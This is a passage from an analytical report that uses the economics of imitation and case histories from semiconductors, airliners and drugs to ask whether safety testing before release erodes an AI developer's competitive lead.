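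So the complaint that testing gives away the lead is strongest when that lead is a few weeks of sales over another American company. Against open-weight developers, a test of two to four weeks uses up between a twentieth and a quarter of the lead, even on the worst assumption. But a six-month delay is longer than most published estimates of that lead, and a leader who waited that long could well find an equivalent model already on sale.

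### How unreleased models distort the figures

Every lead in the table comes from models that outsiders could test, usually because the developer had released them. The time between two releases equals the technological lead only if both companies held their models back equally long. Suppose a rival reaches the leader's capability A days after the leader does. If the leader waits a days before releasing and the rival waits b days, the public sees a lag of

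A + b − a days.

If the leader and the follower both wait two weeks before releasing a model, the gap between their release dates matches the real lead. If the leader waits longer, that gap understates the lead. Anthropic took 105 days to get from its first internal use of Mythos to the release of Fable 5, while Z.ai planned to hold GLM-5.3 for about 14 days. With waits like those, release dates would understate the lead by about 91 days, and an apparent lag of four months would really be about seven. Mythos was an extreme case, so the usual error is probably much smaller.

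Cloutier and colleagues consider the objection that American companies test for longer than Chinese ones, which would make open models seem to catch up faster than they do. They reply that long delays are not new, since GPT-4 was released in 2023 after a 218-day wait. This is a reasonable defence of their trend, because an error that was always present can't explain a change. But the individual lags would still be too short in every period.

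Hidden models can also make a lead look larger than it is, since rivals have them too. Before September 30, 2026, Google had gone more than seven months without a new proprietary model above its smaller Flash class. Its Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 41 on the index of the time, 12 points below GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon then scored 53, level with Astra. Google had presumably been close for some time, so OpenAI's lead over it in early September looked far larger than it was. Missing test results can also exaggerate a lead. Epoch noted in October 2025 that its latest figure probably made open models look further behind than they were, because it did not yet have enough scores for the newest ones.

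Independent testers can correct some of this when developers give them early access. Argon and Carbon were both open only to selected users when Artificial Analysis ranked them, and a ranking of generally available models would have kept Opus 5.5 in first place on October 28. But outside testers can't evaluate a model used only by the company's own staff, and a lead built up during a long release delay would be in models of that kind.

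## How fast do rivals copy new products, and what do semiconductors show?

Release dates don't show when a rival began work on its own version of a model, or how much it learned from the leader's. Economists who studied older industries surveyed the companies directly and got separate figures for how long copying takes and how soon rivals find out what to copy.

### How long copying takes

Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* summarises the first empirical study of the cost of imitating a product, which he published with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner in 1981. They collected data from major firms in the north-eastern United States on 48 new products in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. Rivals had already imitated 34 of these, and the innovating firms estimated what imitating the other 14 would take.

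On average, imitation cost 65 percent as much as the original innovation and took 70 percent as long. But for about half of the products, the imitator either took less than 40 percent as long as the innovator or took longer than the innovator. For about one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as innovating, often because the innovator had know-how from long experience that its patents did not reveal.

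Mansfield and colleagues measured the imitator's time from the start of its research, which could come before or after the innovator's product went on sale, so the 70 percent is not a lag after launch. Suppose an innovator takes 40 months to develop a product and a rival takes 28 months, or 70 percent as long, to copy it. If the rival starts on launch day, its copy arrives 28 months later, but if it starts a year before launch, its copy arrives only 16 months after launch.

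Now suppose the innovator finishes on time but holds the product back for six months. This also delays the rival that was waiting for the launch by six months, but it doesn't delay the rival that started early. The innovator's market lead over the early starter falls from 16 months to 10, while its technological lead stays at 16. The effect of a delay therefore depends heavily on how early rivals start.

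Levin, Klevorick and colleagues surveyed 650 research managers in 130 lines of business for *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (1987). They asked how long a competitor needs to duplicate a new product well enough to significantly affect the market. The table shows how many lines of business had each median answer.

| New product | Within 1 year | 1 to 3 years | Over 3 years, or not in time to matter |
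|---|---|---|---|
| Typical, unpatented | 85 | 39 | 5 |
| Major, unpatented | 25 | 89 | 15 |
| Major, patented | 8 | 64 | 57 |

AI developers rely mostly on secrecy, so their models are best compared with unpatented products. Open-weight models trail closed ones by four to nine months, which by these standards would be normal for copying a typical product and fast for copying a major one. Only 3 of the 129 lines of business that answered said that copying a major unpatented product would take less than six months. American AI developers overtake one another within weeks, which is faster than copying usually is and so fits the assumption that they mostly work independently.

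Competitors have also become quicker over time. Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, measured the time between the first sale of a new product and the arrival of competitors for 46 major innovations. The average fell from almost 33 years at the start of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for innovations from 1967 to 1986. Agarwal and Gort attribute the change mainly to knowledge and skills moving more easily between firms, helped by growing markets. Because they count from the first sale, the interval is close to a market lead. A four-week test would use up about 2 percent of a 3.4-year lead, compared with 57 percent of the seven weeks a leading AI model typically spends in first place.

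### How much patents and head starts protect

Patents explain less of the difference between AI and other industries than one might expect. In the 1981 study, rivals imitated 60 percent of the patented, successful innovations within four years. The firms believed that patents had delayed imitators by less than a few months for about half of the innovations, and by four years or more for about 15 percent. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, reports that a patent raised the cost of copying by less than 20 percent for 23 of 33 products, with drugs the main exception.

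The managers in the 1987 survey also rated ways of protecting the returns from a new product, on a scale from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). Sales and service efforts scored 5.6, lead time 5.4, and moving quickly down the learning curve (cutting costs through experience) 5.1. Patents scored 4.3 and secrecy 3.6. These scores are opinions, and two managers may use the same scale differently, but lead time ranked above patents however Levin and colleagues weighted the answers. This supports developers who say that a head start is valuable and that delays waste it.

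The scores for new production processes support that complaint less, because secrecy scored 4.3 and patents only 3.5. Levin and colleagues explain that a firm can hide how it makes a product but has good reason to advertise the product and get it to customers. An AI developer's model is a product, and its training methods are a process. Releasing the model lets rivals study it, while the methods stay at least partly hidden. A delay keeps both out of view for longer, which protects more of the developer's secrets but shortens its time alone in the market.

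### How early rivals find out

In a 1985 study of 100 American firms, Mansfield directly measured how quickly information leaked to rivals. On average, rivals learned of a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. Details of how the product or process worked generally leaked within about a year.

Rivals will therefore usually know about a three-year project by its halfway point. A competitor that decides to follow can have done 18 months of its own work by launch. Delaying the launch by a month then hides little about the leader's general direction, though it may hide technical details that the competitor needs.

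Levin and colleagues also asked managers how firms learn about a competitor's new product. Managers rated doing their own research most effective, at 5.0, followed by taking the product apart (4.8) and licensing the technology (4.6). Hiring the innovator's researchers and reading publications or attending technical meetings each scored 4.1, and conversations with the innovator's employees scored 3.6. Delaying a release keeps rivals from taking the product apart, but they can still do their own research.

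Conversations may matter more than their low score suggests. *The Sources of Innovation* (von Hippel, 1988) reports that engineers who lack some piece of know-how often ask colleagues at competing firms, because working it out alone is slow and expensive. In at least one industry, von Hippel found that those colleagues were quite uniformly willing to share it. An engineer can ask years before or after a product launches.

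This evidence weakens the argument that a delay protects the technological lead, because that argument assumes the rival is waiting for the release. But the evidence doesn't show that a delay shrinks the lead.

The number of months in the 1985 study probably doesn't apply to AI. If a model's details took a year to leak, they would be no use to rivals, because the developer would have replaced the model long before. The order of events is more likely to apply, because OpenAI's equivalent of Claude Mythos was also well under way before any public release.

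### What chipmakers learn only by producing

The semiconductor industry resembles AI more closely than most industries do. A new generation of memory chips arrives every three to four years, and both leaders and followers have to pay for new research and equipment each time. *Dynamic Catch-Up Strategy, Capability Expansion and Changing Windows of Opportunity* (Shin, 2015) contrasts this with steel, where a leader could be stuck with old furnaces for decades while a newcomer built better ones.

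Chipmaking is also the clearest example of how a release delay could damage the leader's technology, because firms learn by producing. As much as 90 percent of a chip's early output may be faulty, but the share can fall below 10 percent with experience. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, estimated how much this experience is worth and how much of it reaches competitors. They used data on quarterly shipments by 32 firms from 1974 to 1992, covering seven generations of DRAM, the main type of computer memory.

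In their estimates, a firm's costs depend on its total experience E, which is roughly

E = Q + 0.3 × R,

where Q is the number of chips the firm has made so far and R is the number everyone else has made. Each doubling of E cuts the cost of a chip by about 20 percent. A firm thus learns about three times as much from a chip of its own as from a competitor's. It makes no difference whether the competitor is in the same country or abroad.

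Suppose a leader makes 10 million chips before its only rival makes any. The leader then has 10 million chips' worth of experience, and the rival already has 3 million. If the two firms are otherwise identical, the leader's chips cost about a third less to make when the rival starts. If the leader holds its chip back until the rival is ready, it loses that advantage. The leader could in theory keep producing during the delay and store the chips, but firms hold very little stock because chip prices fall so quickly.

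A short delay has a much smaller effect. If a firm produces at a steady rate for three years but loses the first four weeks, it makes 2.6 percent fewer chips. If it learns only from its own experience, its final cost per chip is about 0.8 percent higher. If the chip generation lasted only seven weeks, the same four-week delay would raise the final cost by about 31 percent.

Researchers disagree about whether this loss carries over to the next generation. Irwin and Klenow found that experience with one generation of DRAM helped with the next in only two of seven cases, and then only marginally. If that holds generally, a delay raises the cost of the current chip but barely affects the next one. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, used data from 2004 to 2019 and found a similar learning rate, about 22 percent, but also that experience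 with one technology helps a factory with others. They studied foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, and a foundry may be able to reuse more of what it learns than a memory maker can.

Both estimates depend on economic models, because neither group could observe firms' costs directly. Irwin and Klenow inferred costs from prices and market shares, assuming a particular kind of competition. They also could not tell whether firms learned from rivals through leaks or through deals such as joint ventures.

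An AI developer loses less of this kind of experience by waiting, because it does not have to make a model millions of times to learn how to make one that works. The developer does learn how to run the model cheaply by selling it, which resembles a chipmaker's experience, but it can learn some of this from its own staff's use during the delay.

### How Samsung overtook Japan's memory makers

The memory industry has changed leaders twice. Japanese firms overtook American ones around 1980, and South Korea's Samsung became the largest memory producer in 1993. Samsung made its first 64K DRAM, a chip that holds about 64,000 bits, in 1983. It licensed the design from Micron in the United States and bought manufacturing technology from Sharp in Japan. It built its factory in six months instead of the usual two to three years, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Byung-chul's Final Battle,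 64K DRAM Developed After 9 Years*.

Samsung did not have to reinvent everything. McNicol (1974), in a *Book Reviews* piece on John Tilton's 1971 study of how semiconductor technology spread between countries, noted that firms that adopt an innovation seldom repeat the whole process that produced it. Goldberg and colleagues found no country outside the United States that built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. Much of this technology was transferred by agreement, but the Los Angeles Times (1994) also listed "outright piracy" among the ways technology reached Asian economies.

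A Samsung manager, Chin Dae-je, described the catch-up in The Moscow Times' *Samsung Unveils New Chip* (1994):

| Generation | Samsung's distance behind its rivals |
|---|---|
| 64K | About 5 years |
| 1M | 2 years |
| 4M | 6 months |
| 64M (August 1992) | Ahead |

Samsung thus closed a five-year gap in nine years, gaining just over half a year on its rivals each year. Chin gave these figures while his company was promoting a new chip, and other accounts differ. The Asia Business Daily says Samsung had cut the gap from ten years to four by 1983. ETRI, a Korean research institute that worked on the country's joint 4M project, says Korea completed the design and manufacturing technology in February 1989, a year behind Japan and the United States. In all three accounts, the gap was shrinking.

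None of these accounts attributes the Japanese firms' decline to holding back finished chips. Shin credits Samsung's heavy investment, its speed in moving to mass production and its practice of developing two generations at once. A leader can lose its entire lead to a faster rival without delaying any release, so the loss of a lead is poor evidence that a delay caused it. Delays can still do harm, because a leader has less time to spare when a rival is gaining quickly.

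Samsung completed the design of its 64M chip in August 1992 but still wasn't manufacturing it two years later, because customers were buying 16M chips. In the meantime it developed the 256M chip, which it announced in 1994 as the world's first. According to Shin, Samsung was still at the top more than two decades after getting there. So Samsung stayed ahead in development for at least two years without earning anything from the 64M chip. This gives some support to the view that a developer can keep its technological lead while it delays a release, but the parallel is loose. The chip was probably not yet ready for mass production in 1992, and Samsung gave up few sales by waiting because demand was low.

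Flash memory is a better example of how slowness can hurt a leader. In the 2000s, Japan's Toshiba was quicker to develop new generations of NAND flash memory, but Samsung was quicker to mass-produce them and took the market lead from Toshiba. Shin notes that Toshiba still seemed able to develop chips as well as Samsung could, so it is hard to say whether Samsung took the technological lead too. Like a developer that delays a release, Toshiba was slow to go from development to large-scale sales, but the cause was slower mass production rather than testing.

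### Intel's late process

People who worry about delays can also point to Intel. It created the microprocessor in 1971 and was still the leading producer in 2015, according to Shin. For most of that time it also led in manufacturing, which let it fit more transistors on a chip than its competitors. It lost that lead within a few years, after its 10-nanometre process, a new generation of manufacturing technology, arrived about three years late.

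Intel had planned to introduce the process in 2016. In July 2015, it told investors that the first products would not arrive until the second half of 2017. In April 2018, it postponed volume production to 2019 because too many of the chips were faulty. It shipped a small number in May 2018 and much larger quantities from the middle of 2019.

Intel's competitor was TSMC, which the Taiwanese government set up in 1987 to make chips for other firms. In April 2018, TSMC began volume production with what it calls a 7-nanometre process. Despite its different name, this process fits roughly as many transistors into a given area as Intel's. Apple was selling phones with the new chips by September 2018. In July 2020, Intel announced that its next process was about a year behind its internal target. By then, TSMC had already started volume production with a comparable one.

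If Intel had kept to its original schedule and TSMC had done nothing differently, Intel would have been about two years ahead. Instead it was a little over a year behind, so the delay of roughly three years reduced its technological lead by the same amount. TSMC could not have been waiting to copy Intel's chips, because it had its own process in volume production before Intel did.

Intel's delay was a failure of development, and it affected the company's lead much as a development pause would have. Intel had no working process to withhold, and testing less would not have saved its lead, because customers would have received faulty chips. In a release delay, Intel would have had the process working in 2016 and kept the chips off the market until 2019, while most of its engineers moved on to the next generation. It would have lost a great deal of sales and some manufacturing experience, but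 TSMC would not have reached that generation first.

Intel's experience is therefore a fair warning about stopping work on the next model, as OpenAI did with some of its training in August 2026. But Intel's delay lasted about 78 times as long as OpenAI's two-week stop, although OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for more than two weeks.

A better argument for applying the semiconductor case to safety testing is that lost sales can slow later development. A chipmaker that sells less also produces less, so it learns less and has less money for its next factory. TSMC, by contrast, can gain more experience by combining orders from many customers. Over several years, a chipmaker that loses its market lead can therefore lose its technological lead too. Holding back an AI model could start the same process, but probably not within a few weeks at a company as rich as Anthropic.

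Intel's delays most closely resemble safety delays in how they took up engineers' time. Intel's engineers had to keep repairing one process when they might have been working on the next, which was also late. An AI developer can end up in a similar position when a safety test finds a serious fault.

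## What do races between aircraft makers show?

Aircraft makers face a choice more like an AI developer's than a memory chip maker's, because a faulty airliner can kill everyone on board. They can launch early and risk an accident, or test for longer and risk losing customers. In each of the three races below, one aircraft crashed because of a fault that better testing or a prompt repair could have removed.

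### The Comet and the Boeing 707

Britain's de Havilland Comet was the first jet airliner. The prototype flew in July 1949, and the airline BOAC began carrying passengers in Comets on May 2, 1952. The Boeing 707, which became its main rival, entered service on October 26, 1958, almost six and a half years later.

The Comet cruised above 35,000 feet, twice as high as other airliners of the time, so its cabin needed unusually high pressure. Every flight stretched the metal skin and then relaxed it. Enough repetitions can crack metal, a process engineers call fatigue. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Civil Aircraft Accident* (1955), the report of the official inquiry, nobody realised until about mid-1952 that pressurised cabins needed special precautions against fatigue. De Havilland had tested sections of the cabin at twice the working pressure, well above the legal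 requirement. The company and its regulator both believed that a cabin that survived this test would also survive years of normal flights.

De Havilland ran a proper fatigue test only in 1953, when Comets were already in service. Between July and September, one of the old test sections went through about 16,000 cycles of normal pressure before a window corner cracked and ended the test. The company was planning for 10,000 flights, so the result looked reassuring. However, the earlier overload had permanently stretched the metal around the windows and made it more resistant to fatigue, according to the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*. The Comets that carried passengers had never been through that overload. On January 10, 1954, one of them broke up near Elba after 1,290 pressurised flights, killing all 35 people on board.

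BOAC suspended its Comet services, and engineers modified every part they suspected. They did not suspect cabin fatigue, because of the 1953 test. Comets went back into service on March 23, although nobody had found the cause. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people, and the government withdrew the Comet's permission to fly. Investigators then put a complete Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure in its cabin. The cabin burst after the equivalent of 3,060 flights, including the 1,230 the aircraft had flown before the test.

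These dates allow a rough estimate of how long an earlier test would have taken. The investigators decided on the tank test on April 18 and began it seven weeks later, in early June. De Havilland's own 16,000 cycles took at most three months. A full fatigue test of an unused cabin would therefore have taken about five months, including preparation, and at de Havilland's pace the weakness would probably have appeared within three weeks of starting the cycles. BOAC flew Comets on trial for a year before carrying passengers. If de Havilland had run the test during that year, the test alone need not have delayed the launch.

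The company would still have had to strengthen the cabin. It is hard to say how long that would have taken, partly because the Comet 4, which returned the type to airline service in October 1958, was also larger and had different engines. If testing and repair had delayed the first Comet by 23 months, it would have entered service in April 1954, the month the real Comets stopped flying, and still have been four and a half years ahead of the 707.

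The Comet was out of airline service for four and a half years and returned about three weeks before the 707 entered service. De Havilland built 114 Comets, and Boeing built 1,010 of the 707.

The crashes don't explain all of that difference. Boeing had started work on its jet before the Comet's fatal crashes and flew a prototype in July 1954. The 707 also carried roughly twice as many passengers, so it would have been a formidable competitor anyway. Boeing's engineers designed it to survive a crack in any critical part, whereas de Havilland relied on parts lasting for a calculated safe life. According to the FAA, the whole industry learned from the Comet how pressurised cabins wear out, so de Havilland's rivals gained that knowledge without suffering the crashes themselves.

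De Havilland did not skip a test it knew it needed, and the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation inquiry concluded that the company had followed what was then good engineering practice. The Comet is therefore good evidence that the quality of a test matters as much as its length, though it is poor evidence about the effects of skimping on safety. Delaying the Comet's release for the 1953 test would have achieved nothing, because that test gave the wrong result. Since 1956, British rules have required a fatigue test on a complete cabin not already used for strength tests.

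### The DC-10 and the Lockheed L-1011

The next race, between the McDonnell Douglas DC-10 and the Lockheed L-1011, is the strongest evidence for the value of speed. Both were American wide-body airliners with three engines, and they competed for the same customers. The DC-10 first flew on August 29, 1970, and the L-1011 followed 11 weeks later. The DC-10 entered airline service on August 5, 1971, and the L-1011 on April 26, 1972. The gap had grown to almost nine months, mainly because Rolls-Royce, which made the L-1011's engines, went bankrupt. McDonnell Douglas built 386 DC-10s for airlines, while Lockheed built 250 L-1011s and then stopped making airliners.

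On June 12, 1972, ten months after the DC-10 entered service, the rear cargo door blew off an American Airlines DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario. The pilots landed the plane, and all 67 people on board survived. Investigators found that the door had not latched properly and that a mechanism meant to prevent this had failed. Dan Applegate, an engineering director at a subcontractor, warned in a memo that more doors would come open and that he expected this to destroy aircraft. The FAA could have required repairs, but it let McDonnell Douglas recommend them to airlines instead. On March 3, 1974, a cargo door blew off a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people on board died.

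The DC-10 lost little flying time after the disaster because regulators ordered changes to the door but did not ground the aircraft. McDonnell Douglas kept building DC-10s until 1989. If only months and sales count, it gained nine months by being first, lost none because of the door and outsold its rival by more than half. A company can keep its lead after a fatal accident, even one that followed a clear warning.

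McDonnell Douglas's head start contributed to those sales, but so did offering a long-range version years before Lockheed did. Lockheed was late because its supplier went bankrupt, so the race doesn't show that McDonnell Douglas won by testing less.

Repairing the door also wouldn't have taken away the advantage McDonnell Douglas gained by launching first. The DC-10 was already on the market when the Windsor incident happened, and airlines could have modified the doors of aircraft they already owned. Even an extra month of work on the door before launch would have used up only about a ninth of the company's head start.

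### The 737 MAX and the Airbus A320neo

In the third race, the pressure was on Boeing, the company that was behind. In December 2010, Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 with new engines that were expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15 percent. A month later, Boeing's head of commercial aircraft told employees that Boeing would probably not put new engines on its 737. He preferred to introduce a completely new aircraft towards the end of the decade.

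The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) credits American Airlines with changing Boeing's mind. The airline had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, but in the spring of 2011 it reportedly told Boeing that it was about to order hundreds from Airbus. In August, Boeing launched the 737 MAX, a 737 with new engines, and announced commitments for 496 of them. One analyst estimated that new engines would cost about $3 billion and a new aircraft $10 billion. Airbus's A320neo entered service in January 2016, and the MAX followed 16 months later, in May 2017.

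The MAX's larger engines made it less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and a Boeing engineer raised concerns about this in 2015. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and judged the condition catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing did not tell airline pilots that MCAS existed, and a main aim of the MAX programme was to spare airlines the cost of simulator training.

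False sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight on October 29, 2018, and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight on March 10, 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a repair there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, but it let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that "tremendous financial pressure" to compete with the A320neo led Boeing to cut costs, protect the schedule and avoid slowing the production line, and that these aims put passengers at risk in several instances. Democratic staff wrote the report, but they drew on Boeing's own emails and test records. They did not estimate how many months Boeing saved by relying on one sensor, and a draft FAA review found that the company had complied with the rules.

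The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for just over 20 months, from March 13, 2019 to November 18, 2020. MAX deliveries fell from 256 in 2018 to 57 in 2019 and 27 in 2020. Counting all models, Boeing delivered 806 airliners in 2018 and Airbus delivered 800. In 2019, Boeing delivered 380 and Airbus 863. By October 2026, Airbus had built 4,855 A320neos and Boeing had built 2,515 MAXs.

The grounding accounts for only part of that gap. Airbus started 16 months earlier, the pandemic cut demand for aircraft in 2020, and the FAA briefly grounded some MAXs again in 2024 after a panel blew out in flight. Many customers came back. Cancellations exceeded new orders by 529 in 2020, but Boeing won 883 net orders in 2023. The first grounding directly cost about $20 billion, nearly three times the $7 billion that Boeing had been expected to save by not designing a new aircraft.

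### Time saved and time lost

| Aircraft and rival | Time needed to find or fix the fault | Time out of service because of it | Number built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet and 707 | About 5 months to test; repair time unknown | 54 months | 114 and 1,010 |
| DC-10 and L-1011 | Unknown | None | 386 and 250 |
| 737 MAX and A320neo | Unknown, but probably under 20 months | 20 months | 2,515 and 4,855 |

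Twenty months is a pessimistic estimate of how long Boeing would have needed to fix the MAX before launch, because engineers and regulators spent part of the grounding on other problems that emerged during it. If Boeing had needed all 20 months, the MAX would have entered service in January 2019, three years behind the A320neo. Boeing would have lost about as many months as it eventually did, but without the crashes.

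A company that is deciding whether to skip a test doesn't know that an accident will follow. Suppose the test takes s months, and skipping it adds a probability q of an accident that takes the product off the market for G months. On average, skipping the test saves time only if

s > q × G.

With the Comet's figures of 5 and 54 months, skipping the test loses time if q is above about 9 percent. For an AI model with a four-week test and a hypothetical six-month withdrawal, the threshold is about 15 percent. These thresholds count only the company's own time and would be lower if they included deaths or compensation.

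We can't estimate q from these three races, because they are well known partly for their disasters. Other manufacturers may have cut similar corners without an accident, and no public inquiry would have recorded it. The three cases show how large the loss can be, but not how often it happens.

Races between aircraft makers suggest that the most valuable delay may come after launch. BOAC resumed Comet flights without knowing why the first one had broken up, airlines flew DC-10s with doors that still needed repair, and the FAA let the MAX fly after the Lion Air crash. The accidents that followed these decisions killed 524 people. Waiting at that point could have reduced sales, but it would not have delayed the launch. An AI developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it within hours, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so testing before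 release matters more for open-weight models.

Delay also threatens a leader's position less in airliners than in AI models. A five-month test would have used up 6 percent of the Comet's head start over the 707, but five months is about three times as long as a leading AI model typically stays in first place. Every aircraft maker needed a certificate before it could carry passengers, so a company that tested carefully did not have to fear a rival launching without one.

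The penalty for an accident is probably also heavier for an aircraft maker than for an AI developer. Investigators recovered about 70 percent of the Comet that crashed near Elba and traced the break-up to one small area of its cabin roof. Regulators could then ground one type while its competitors flew. If criminals use several AI models to plan a fraud or write malicious software, victims may never learn which model helped. A developer that skips tests may then lose no time, even when its model has done harm.

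## What happens in pharmaceuticals, where testing is compulsory?

A new drug spends about eight years in compulsory testing and review before its maker can sell it, yet companies still compete to be first. The industry therefore shows how a lead can survive a much longer delay than any AI developer has accepted.

A new drug takes about 14 years on average to go from early research to launch, according to *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies*. Finding a promising molecule takes four and a half years, and testing it outside the human body takes another year. Trials in people then run in three phases. Phase I mainly checks safety in a small group and lasts a year and a half. Phase II looks for signs that the drug works in patients, and phase III tests it on many more of them. These two phases last two and a half years each. The company then sends its results to a regulator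 (in the United States, the Food and Drug Administration, or FDA). If the regulator approves the drug, it launches about 18 months after the application.

Only those last 18 months closely resemble a release delay. During the trials nobody knows whether the drug works, and most candidates fail, so the trials are part of development. By the review, the product is finished and the company's researchers can work on other drugs.

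Rivals can follow much of this from outside. Patent offices usually publish applications 18 months after filing, years before the drug goes on sale. Trials need hospitals and volunteers, and American law requires companies to list most later-stage trials in a public register. Tyrchan and Muresan (2012), in *How often do follow-on activities occur*, traced follow-on work on one large family of drug targets through 11,827 patents, using a database that links patents to compounds and the proteins they act on. A competitor can use the same kind of data to find out which protein a company is targeting, then look for a different molecule that acts on it.

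### Followers that started before the launch

DiMasi and Paquette (2004), in *The Economics of Follow-on Drug Research and Development*, studied 72 drug classes, which are groups of drugs that treat the same conditions and have a similar structure or work in the same way. The first drug was the only one in its class for a median of 10.2 years in the 1970s, but only 1.2 years for classes that began between 1995 and 1998. The ulcer drug Tagamet, which the FDA approved in August 1977, had no direct competitor until Zantac in June 1983. The painkiller Celebrex was approved on the last day of 1998, and Vioxx followed less than five months later.

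A rival drug that went on sale 1.2 years after the first drug's launch must have been in development before that launch, because the trials alone take far longer than 1.2 years. DiMasi and Paquette's data on trials confirm this.

| Approval of first drug in class | Followers already tested in people | Followers already in phase III |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 17% | 3% |
| 1970s | 27% | 13% |
| 1980–84 | 50% | 11% |
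| 1985–89 | 67% | 39% |
| 1990–94 | 92% | 45% |
| 1995–98 | 96% | 67% |

DiMasi and Paquette conclude that drug companies race one another and seldom imitate a proven success. In a substantial number of cases, a drug that reached the market later had entered human trials before the one that reached it first.

Later work from the same research centre, at Tufts University, also finds companies racing to develop drugs in the same class, but the first drug's lead has stopped shrinking. *Competitive Development in Pharmacologic Classes* (DiMasi and Chakravarthy, 2016) found a median of 2.7 years between the first and second drugs across 43 classes. For classes that began between 2005 and 2011, the figure was 2.3 years, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Tufts CSDD says drug companies are in competitive development races* (2015). The earlier low of 1.2 years came from only 18 classes and may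 have been partly chance. In the 2005–2011 classes, 90 percent of followers had already begun trials when the first drug won approval. The share for 1998–2011 as a whole was 66 percent, according to Mezher's *Competition Quickly Follows First-In-Class Approvals* (2015).

The industry has an interest in this conclusion, because critics accuse it of wasting money on copies. *Competitiveness in follow-on drug R&D* (DiMasi and Faden, 2011), which also found racing, acknowledges a grant from the drug makers' trade association. But the argument depends mainly on the dates of trials and approvals, which are hard to slant. A more serious weakness is that DiMasi and Paquette counted only classes that eventually had a second drug. This leaves out leaders that no rival ever matched, so the typical lead is longer than these medians.

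Rivals racing in parallel could still have learned from the leader by reading its patents years before the launch. Either way, they weren't waiting for the launch, so holding the drug back would not have slowed them. If only the leader had to do three extra months of tests, it would have lost about a fifth of its 1.2-year market lead. It would have lost the whole lead if the follower could have skipped the usual 18 months between application and launch.

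### Does the first drug win?

Being first to market is worth less than drug companies tend to believe. *Pharma's first-to-market advantage*, McKinsey's analysis of past launches, finds that later drugs won in more than half of the drug classes it covers. It also finds that the first drug had a weak advantage on average, which disappeared in many markets.

Each class has one first drug and usually several later ones, so the figure for later drugs looks worse for the leader than it is. In a class of four, the first drug would win only a quarter of the time if order made no difference, so winning 40 percent of the time would be better than chance.

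The first company's advantage was largest, at 13 percentage points above what McKinsey counts as a fair market share, when it won approval for additional uses faster than its rivals. Later drugs did best when they came second, arrived within a year of the first and had a large company behind them. A fast follower can therefore take much of the market, which supports developers who worry about even short delays. *Addressing the challenge of high-priced prescription drugs*, a review of the research, is also more positive about being first, crediting the first drug with a significant advantage in market share. It describes later drugs competing on price, as when MSD sold its hepatitis C treatment Zepatier for 40 percent less than the first drug of its kind.

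A better drug can overcome a late start. Zantac eventually outsold Tagamet despite arriving almost six years later. Lipitor was the fifth statin, a type of cholesterol drug, to reach the American market. It arrived nine years after the first and became the world's best-selling medicine.

FDA ratings suggest that such improvements are common. The agency gives a priority rating to drugs that seem to offer a real gain over existing treatments. About a third of the follower drugs in DiMasi and Paquette's study received that rating, as did more than half in the later Tufts study. Managers also told DiMasi and Paquette that having the best drug in a class increasingly mattered more to them than having the first. Extra months spent improving a product may therefore recover the sales lost to the delay, but a safety test that finds nothing to fix brings no such gain.

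### When the first product waits longest

Medical devices provide the closest measurement of a testing burden that falls mainly on the leader. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), the economist Ariel Dora Stern compared the FDA's approval times for the first device of a type with those for later ones. She studied 847 approvals in 249 product categories between 1977 and 2007, according to OrthoStreams' *What’s the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015). Pioneers waited 7.2 months (34 percent) longer than followers, which implies waits of roughly 28 and 21 months.

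If a rival applies for approval one year after the pioneer and both wait equally long, the pioneer has the market to itself for 12 months. With Stern's average waiting times, it has only 4.8 months, even though its technological lead is the same.

Most pioneers lose a smaller share than that, because their rivals are further behind. The extra wait equals 16 to 21 percent of the time a pioneer can expect to be alone in the market, according to *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*, from the Smith School of Business. Stern roughly calculates that the delay adds up to at least 7 percent of the cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

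Stern found that a technology's novelty made little difference to how long approval took. The main problem was that companies and reviewers hadn't settled what evidence an application should contain. Implantable defibrillators, which correct dangerous heart rhythms, had been on the market since 1983. FDAnews reports in *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* that when the FDA began putting some modified versions in a new category in 1998, these took longer to approve, even though the agency had years of experience with defibrillators.

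Written guidance from the FDA on what it wanted cut approval times for later applicants by about 40 percent on average, according to Stern's 2014 version of the paper. The reduction was 6.6 months for drug-releasing stents and 2.8 months for heart valves. Stern also found that firms short of money made up a smaller share of pioneers than of followers, by 25 to 52 percent. Some may have chosen to let a richer company go first.

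For drugs, by contrast, earlier studies that Stern cites found that the FDA treats the early ones in a class more favourably than later ones. But the first drugs may still spend longer in trials. Among drugs that the FDA approved from 2010 to 2014, the first in a class averaged 9.8 years in trials and later ones 8.9, according to *Timelines of translational science*.

An AI developer is probably more like the device maker. The first company whose model shows a new dangerous ability has to work out with its testers what counts as safe enough, and the next company can use that standard.

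### Why testing rarely costs a drug maker its lead

The leader's most important protection, which aircraft makers also had, is that rivals have to pass the same tests. If both companies spend eight years in trials and review, the gap between their launches is the same as the gap between their starting dates, so testing delays both without eroding the lead.

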